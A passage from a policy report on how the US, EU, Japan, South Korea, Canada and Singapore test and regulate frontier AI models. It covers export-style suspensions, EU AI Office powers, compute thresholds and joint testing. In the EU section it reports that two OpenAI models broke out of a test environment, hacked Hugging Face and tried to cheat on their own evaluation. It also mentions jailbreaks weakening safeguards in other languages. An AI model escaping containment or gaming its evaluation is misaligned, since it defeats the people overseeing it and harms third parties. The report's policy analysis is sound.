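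The framework may have settled much of June's uncertainty for the companies at the meetings, since a rule kept from the public can still be clear to those who have to follow it. Smaller developers were worse off. Fortune (2026) found that companies with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them or what a submission would involve. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

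Fortune also noted a report that the framework limits a developer's employees from using a model while the government examines it. Companies often use new models internally for weeks before launch, and public testers rarely learn much about the risks of this internal use. Such a limit could be one of the most useful parts of the framework, but outsiders can't confirm that it exists or how strict it is.

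Allied governments faced the same problem. In August, Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners. This mattered to Britain because in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August with questions about its handling of both companies. They asked which officials evaluate risk, which ones decide, and what part the US center plays. They also asked whether a company can see the evidence against its model, reply to it and appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A day later the White House still had not published it, according to CBS News.

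### The September pact

At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, undergo independent audits, and have a board-level committee review how well the controls were working. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no way of enforcing it.

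Unlike the August framework, the pact is public, so journalists and investors can at least ask whether a company has done what it promised. It also covers a company's overall conduct, whereas section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact as a step towards self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

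The pact would have done little to settle the June disputes. Anthropic already had staff working on safeguards and outside testers checking them, and it disagreed with the government about how serious one jailbreak was. An independent auditor could have offered a second opinion, but Lutnick would not have had to accept it.

### Fast action and unclear criteria

The Anthropic case shows that the government can act faster when it already has broad powers. Within hours of Lutnick's letter, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. The agencies working on section 3 needed two months just to design a voluntary process, and an ordinary rule with a public comment period could easily have taken longer. If Fable 5 had been giving foreign intelligence services new ways to break into American networks, a delay of weeks would have been very harmful.

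The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. That seems wrong for Fable 5, because users reached the model through servers, and Anthropic and its cloud partners could cut off their access in an evening. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can take back once they are released.

The available evidence suggests that the danger was small, in which case speed matters less. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code. Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials may have had classified information suggesting otherwise, but the government has not published anything that contradicts these results.

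The two sides also had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Lutnick could reasonably have given that more weight. But without published criteria, Anthropic had to negotiate for 18 days to find out what would satisfy him.

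The senators warned that this uncertainty would spread, because customers who can't predict whether a model will stay available may choose a Chinese one instead. They mentioned a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence of a lasting shift, since share prices move for many reasons. Still, a business that had built products on Fable 5 would have had good reason to look for a backup.

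The government could have acted quickly and been clearer. Congress could create an emergency power that takes effect immediately, expires after a fixed period, and requires officials to show the company their evidence. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

GPT-5.6 is the better test of whether vagueness changed behaviour. No law clearly required OpenAI to hold back the model, and the company believed its safeguards were adequate. It held the model back anyway, two weeks after a competitor lost its main products overnight. OpenAI might also have agreed to a purely voluntary request, since it wanted good relations with the administration and expected a short delay. But it could not know whether refusing would bring an "is informed" letter of its own, and that uncertainty gave White House officials influence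 over a release they had no stated power to stop.

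## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office in January 2024, and the EU adopted the AI Act that June. Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, test it, order changes and fine the developer. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the marked-up statute in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

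The Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and a clause reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* makes every mention of the Office a reference to the Commission. According to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the text, the Commission must entrust enforcement of the model rules to the Office but remains free to organise its own departments. The Commission could therefore merge the Office's staff into another department, but only EU legislators could remove the power to fine a developer.

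### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

The European Commission's *Article 91*, a page in its online edition of the Act, describes the first formal step, a request for information. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

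Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can then evaluate the model if the developer's information was not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The words "in particular" suggest that it can act without an alert. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the text doesn't require the Board's consent.

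The Act mentions access to source code and through an API, the connection business customers use, and leaves the rest to "further appropriate technical means". The Commission filled in most of the detail in July 2026 with procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can now ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers did. Developers must remove constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. The Commission could plausibly use that clause to demand a version of the model with its safeguards off, although the rules don't mention safeguards.

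Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the milder order depends on a prior evaluation, but the clause on recalls doesn't mention one. A developer facing a recall would surely argue that the Commission should have tested the model first.

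The Act calls these orders "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million. The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, gives misleading answers, disobeys an order or withholds a model from evaluation. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

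That would be slow in an emergency, so the procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has made a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The four articles don't mention interim measures and authorised the Commission only to work out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. Even so, a developer would know roughly what the Commission had to show, whereas Anthropic did not know what the US government had to show when it acted against the company in June 2026.

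### When the powers took effect

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models began |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers under Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 began |
| 10 August 2026 | The procedural rules entered into force |
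| 2 August 2027 | The duties extend to models that were on the market before August 2025 |

For a year, then, developers had duties that nobody could enforce. Legislators intended this as a period of adjustment.

The Digital Omnibus left the four articles on information, evaluation, measures and fines unchanged. It mainly widened the Office's remit to include products as well as models. With some exceptions, the Office is now solely responsible for AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It can also inspect companies remotely or on site. This should help with agents, whose dangers depend on both the model and the tools and permissions around it.

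The same law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. The law took about eight months to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, going by the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That is quick for EU legislation, but changing the UK institute's remit took only a letter from a British minister.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

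The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't explain how to measure generality. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed a rough test. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations, such as multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow for exceptions, so a large model that only transcribes speech would not count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

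Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and adopt a copyright policy, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

Systemic risk here means a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Taken literally, that might describe only the best one or two models at any time, and identifying them would first require agreement on which tests to use.

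Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Loss of control is therefore clearly within the Office's remit, whereas it is debatable whether the US center's task list covers it.

### The compute threshold

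To avoid a dispute over every model, the Act uses a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. For language models, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor is six because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

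Two models whose developers published the necessary figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests in early 2025.

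A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A model that has fallen far behind its competitors might qualify, since the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

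The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its test results and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model like R1 could therefore come under the stricter rules despite its modest training. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a new assessment after six months.

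The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training begins, so they know early which rules to plan for. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, such as teaching a small model with a stronger model's outputs. They can also let a model reason for longer when it answers a question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

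The threshold also covers too many models as the frontier advances, because models that were impressive in 2024 still exceed it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but lowering it would cover many harmless models along with more of the efficient ones, and raising it would exempt harmless models but miss more of the efficient ones. Designation can correct individual omissions below the threshold if the Office has enough staff to notice them.

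### Whether the Office can test unreleased models

The Act does not make clear whether the Office can demand access to a model before its launch, and this matters more for frontier evaluation than the exact threshold. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, so the Office has no right to test it.

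No court has ruled on the question, but there are reasons to think the Act also applies to models before launch. Developers must notify the Commission while they are still building a model that will cross the threshold, which would be strange if the Act covered only launched models. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The Commission can also use interim measures to stop a model from reaching the market, and such an order would be hard to justify without seeing the model.

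Under the cautious reading, the Office would have a clear right of access to a model only from the day of launch. It could still order changes or a recall, but these would be of little use for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The Office would also have no clear right of access to a powerful model while a company used it internally for months.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and general. For example, developers must evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. To make such duties workable, the Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants. It published the code on 10 July 2025.

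The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of each risk they will accept, test the model against those levels, and send the Office a report on the results. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

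The Code of Practice is much more specific than the AI Act, but it leaves the hardest judgment, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies. The Office then has to decide whether the level each developer sets is reasonable. The exception for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator could become a loophole, because few organisations can test frontier models.

The initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign at all, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the major Chinese developers was on the first list, in August 2025. (The 180 or so organisations that Xinhua mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

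Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show compliance until formal technical standards exist, and the Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission's guidelines warn that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they are doing. If Meta objected mainly to uncertainty, refusing to sign may have increased it.

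### Incident reports and a company blog

An incident in July 2026 showed how much can depend on one undefined or loosely defined word. Two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation.

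Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. He also wanted the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The powers were still days from taking effect, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This break-in at a software company doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Code of Practice is broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires a first report within five days. OpenAI had signed the Code, which therefore supports Benifei's complaint more strongly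 than the Act does.

### Staff, outside experts and the first requests

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. The whole Office is larger, but much of it works on other things, including promoting the use of AI. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office "adequate" people, money and technology, but doesn't define "adequate".

The Office plans to make up for its small size with outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents. It can also draw on the scientific panel, which has up to 60 independent members and can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a public call.

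Finding independent evaluators elsewhere may be harder. The procedural rules require the Commission to consider any contracts an expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rules don't automatically exclude experts with such contracts, and developers can object to the Commission's choice. But a strict approach to independence would rule out some of the best candidates, as it would in hiring at the US center.

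The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose clients include model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints.

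The AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information", a phrase from EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction and requires developers to supply what the Commission asks for. A company that relied on the competition-law meaning and declined to answer could therefore be taking a risk.

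As of early December 2026, the Office has not published a completed evaluation of a frontier model or announced any fine or order to restrict a model. It may be running tests, since nothing obliges it to announce them. But outsiders can't yet judge the quality of its testing, whereas they can judge the UK institute's from its published results on cyber ranges and the US center's from its reports on Chinese models.

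### How the EU obtained Mythos 5

The EU obtained one of the most tightly restricted models, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tested it instead of the AI Office. On 10 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA Mythos 5 and that testing was already under way. ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners first received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

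Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that the Commission negotiated instead of issuing a formal demand. Its power to demand models had taken effect more than five weeks earlier. The threat of a demand may have helped, but Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI also gave ENISA access.

A formal demand might have started a legal dispute. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to approved partners, and if none of them was in the EU, the company could have argued that the model was not on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model, was open to the general public. American export controls could make such a dispute worse. If the US government again barred foreigners from a model while the Commission demanded access to it, the developer could not obey both.

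The three-month wait was also long given how quickly Anthropic was improving the model. The company released a stronger version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, two months after ENISA's access became public.

### Slow enforcement and deterrence

Critics see the Office as proof that a detailed law achieves little without technical staff. The EU spent years negotiating the Act, and the Office's powers began only two years after it entered into force, while the UK institute tested models without a statute. A team of 36 has to read developers' reports, run or supervise evaluations, and now monitor products as well, and it would have the same work even if every definition were clear.

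Another complaint concerns the member states, which share enforcement of the Act with the Commission (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which national authority would act as their contact point, according to 高. This delay has little bearing on frontier models, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for them.

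The best reply to the critics is that the Office has had its powers for only four months. It also never intended to start with fines. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. It has received information from them and discussed their practices since 2025. On this view, the powers have some effect even when unused, because developers answer questions and improve their safeguards knowing that the Office could compel them to.

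That is plausible but hard to check from outside, because the discussions are confidential and several companies were already testing their models and publishing safety reports before the Act applied. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer changed a model or delayed a launch after the Office raised a concern, but no such case is public.

A deterrent also depends on whether developers think the Office could carry out its threat. Requesting information takes few people, but testing a frontier model with access to its weights takes specialists, secure computers and weeks of work. A developer that doubts the Office has these resources may not worry much about an evaluation. Hiring more testers would make the threat more credible, even if the Office never issued a fine.

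## The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore each set up an AI safety institute in 2024. None of the institutes can make a developer hand over a model, and only South Korea has written its institute into a statute. No leading frontier developer is based in any of the four countries, so the institutes have little leverage when they ask for early access.

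In an April 2026 draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office grouped foreign bodies by how they work. Britain and the United States build testing skills inside government, the EU sets rules for the market, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and outside researchers. The plan proposes that Japan combine the best of all these approaches. This is ambitious because the institute had only 31 staff, some of them part-time.

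### Japan's flexible remit

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, and it opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is part of IPA, a government technology agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with five research and technical bodies. A council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

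Japan's institute has a very loose remit. In a July presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes "setting the scope flexibly, while considering global trends". Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, as well as physical, psychological and economic harm. That definition is broad enough to include frontier testing and almost anything else to do with AI.

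In practice the institute has mostly written guidance, including guides to evaluation, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality, and the job of a company's chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on subjects such as robots and health care, and its staff help draft international standards. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool. But the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) doesn't name any frontier model that the institute has tested by itself.

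Japan's Cabinet Office found that the country's AI institute had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute relied on partner research bodies and on contractors such as the electronics company NEC, and published their work under its own name. It had not examined models for back doors or deliberate malfunctions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

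The institute's own report gives another reason. It describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many partners follow different rules for handling information, and says the layers of governance make it hard to respond "flexibly and promptly". The institute was therefore free to take up a new subject but slow to act on it. The loose remit may have made this worse, since each ministry could find something useful in a general guide and none had to insist on frontier tests. This is an inference, because neither document identifies the remit's wording as a cause.

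Funding has since increased. The institute received ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and the government set aside ¥8.8 billion for it in the next supplementary budget. The second sum is almost $60 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, nearly six times the US center's regular annual allocation. Only part of this money is for frontier testing, because it also pays for work on Japanese-language output, AI agents and robots that work alongside people. A supplementary budget is a poor basis for permanent jobs, and the Cabinet Office accepts that the institute needs stable funding.

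Staffing will take longer to fix. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for 200 people, to match Britain, but the April plan aims for 60 within about a year and 100 by fiscal 2028. Civil service pay makes it hard to compete for researchers, so a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has proposed letting the institute pay more than other government employers. Meanwhile, the Cabinet Office has been asking ministries to lend it 13 officials.

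### What Japan's AI law changed

Japan's 2025 AI law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), never mentions the institute. It creates an AI headquarters in which the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet prepare a national plan, and that plan assigns work to the institute. The government can change these tasks by adopting a new plan, without going back to parliament.

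The law may have given the government an ambiguous power over developers. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or provide AI products to "cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government". An official could argue that pre-deployment evaluation is such a measure and that a company must therefore supply its model. The company could reply that Article 16, on investigating harmful uses of AI, refers to guidance, advice and information. But the same article also includes "other necessary measures", which could be read broadly. For now the dispute would have little practical effect, because the law contains no penalty for refusing.

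The looseness is deliberate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the law follows a Japanese tradition of non-binding guidelines and a philosophy of "agile governance", which holds that rigid rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete. This is the main argument for vague mandates, and Japan has adopted it as national policy.

There is some evidence that Japan's approach works. The cabinet approved its first AI plan in December 2025, and the second followed by July 2026, which is fast for a national government. The second plan, from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026), called for the institute to evaluate frontier models "proactively" to deter threats to national security, and to assess their cyber capabilities. It also promised a way for test results to feed into government rules and the work of ministries, which the British and American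 bodies lack. It is unclear whether the institute can do this work, since the Cabinet Office found in April that the institute could not yet run such tests itself.

The Cabinet Office is considering whether to become a joint supervisor of the institute, which would give Japan's main AI policy office more direct control. The April plan notes that this would require a change in the law, presumably because statute already settles who supervises IPA. Ministers can therefore give the institute new work more easily than they can simplify the structure that slows it down.

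The institute also has agreements with two American developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarizes a memorandum on exchanging information and good practice in evaluation. The institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) summarizes a similar memorandum with OpenAI, which provides for sharing views and continuing to talk. Neither summary mentions access to models. On the day of the OpenAI agreement, Japan's finance minister announced that OpenAI had given some of the country's financial institutions access to GPT-5.5 to help prevent cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* (2026). OpenAI may also have given the institute access that the summary doesn't mention.

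### South Korea's statute

South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The Act and its detailed decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

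Article 12 of the Act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks. The institute is to analyse risks, study policy, develop evaluation methods and standards, cooperate with other countries, and help with the safety duties the Act places on developers. The decree can add tasks. This mandate is clearer than the Japanese one, and a minister who wanted the institute to spend its time promoting Korean AI would have to bypass the list.

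The protection is only partial, because under the Act the minister "may" operate the institute. A future minister could presumably close it or withhold its funding without asking parliament.

Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the institute will "oversee" safety and trust assessments, which suggests more authority than Article 12 gives it. The powers belong to the science ministry, which can demand documents, inspect companies it suspects of breaking the rules, and order them to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size is trivial for a frontier developer, although many companies would comply to avoid a public fight with a government.

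The Act's safety duties apply to "high-performance AI". The science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This is ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of systems above the Korean threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare for safety incidents. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts would add risk-based criteria and require developers to submit the results of their safety work.

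When the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model met the bar, according to a news report carried by Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. That seems doubtful on compute alone, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The additional risk criteria may explain the difference, or officials may have wanted figures from the developers, few of whom publish them. Either way, the duties the institute was supposed to help enforce applied to nobody at first. Models have since become more powerful, so this may have changed.

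The Act also uses a similar-sounding label, "high-impact AI", for systems used in sensitive areas. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists the assessment of schoolchildren as one such area. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls the two labels confusing because one system could fall under both and face two sets of requirements. That is a burden, but it isn't really ambiguous, since a company can work out which duties follow from each label. Even an exact threshold can be misread, however. The Stimson paper gives the threshold in operations per second, which measures how fast a computer runs, whereas the rule counts all the operations used in training.

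Compared with Japan, South Korea has a statute that gives its institute a fixed list of tasks and gives the ministry a way to obtain developers' own safety results. The statute doesn't provide early access to foreign models. The institute's best-documented model tests are its joint exercises with other countries, which it could have joined without a statute.

### Research partners in Canada and Singapore

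Canada's government promised its AI institute C$50 million over five years in the 2024 budget and opened it that November. The institute belongs to the federal innovation department and has no statute. Its initials, CAISI, are also those of the US center's second name. Most of its research takes place outside the institute. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses, while CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds academics who propose their own.

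This division affects what Canada works on. Competitive grants reward original questions that take a year or more to answer, so they suit alignment research much better than hurried tests of unreleased models. Canada has excellent universities for such research. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, an international research fund worth about ¥3 billion according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Independent academics hold many of the grants, which makes the research harder for a minister to redirect, but also means the government can't easily send them to examine a new model at short notice.

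Singapore went further in 2024 by making the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. The centre does research, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, deals with industry and policy.

Singapore's institute concentrates on how AI behaves in actual use. In a paper for other evaluators, it explains how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. It advises testers to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment and representative data, and judge both the result and how the system reached it. This specialism makes sense for a country whose companies mostly build products on other people's models. A bank in Singapore, for example, needs to know whether its customer service agent will leak account details, which it can't learn from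 a general score for the underlying model.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also ran a public red-teaming challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 round. These exercises find problems that an English-speaking laboratory would miss, but the Singapore challenge tested released models for bias, which is very different from testing whether an unreleased model can attack a network.

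Canada and Singapore both resemble what Matland calls experimental implementation. Researchers at both institutes have used the freedom of a vague mandate productively. That freedom has led them towards work on methods and research, and neither institute has published a pre-deployment evaluation comparable to Britain's.

### The international network and its new name

All four institutes belong to the international network that the US center helped launch in 2024. The other members are Australia, the EU, France, Kenya, the UK and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's name from International Network of AI Safety Institutes to International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute became coordinator and described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, according to MLex's *International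 Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's mandate as well as its name. But the network had already run three joint testing exercises, all mainly about how to measure models, so the new name described what members were already doing. It may also have made membership easier for the Trump administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. The Japanese, Korean, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have all kept the word.

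In the first exercise, a pilot in late 2024, members all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its ability in several languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that they used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. Without such comparisons, two governments could mistake a difference in their software settings for a difference between models.

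Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. It covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu, and two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Members translated thousands of prompts about crime, privacy and other risks, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the most effective way around them. The automated judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed, so members concluded that people who know the language still need to check the results. Australia contributed researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

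The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents. It tested whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they handled cybersecurity tasks, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools, so a small change in the setup can lead them to take different steps.

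By the time it met in Seoul in July 2026, the network had developed these lessons into its first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for independent evaluators. The guide covers choosing tests that match a purpose, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping proper logs. Canada's institute added a paper on what evaluators should publish, which argues that they should be open about aims and methods but withhold material such as working jailbreaks and dangerous biological data.

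### What small institutes gain from joint tests

Joint testing helps most with language. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Korean is a real flaw, since anyone can translate a question. Britain's institute has more money and staff than Kenya's representatives, but it needs Kiswahili speakers to judge answers in Kiswahili. Shared tools also save small institutes years of engineering. The pilot and the language tests used downloadable models, so they didn't need any developer's consent.

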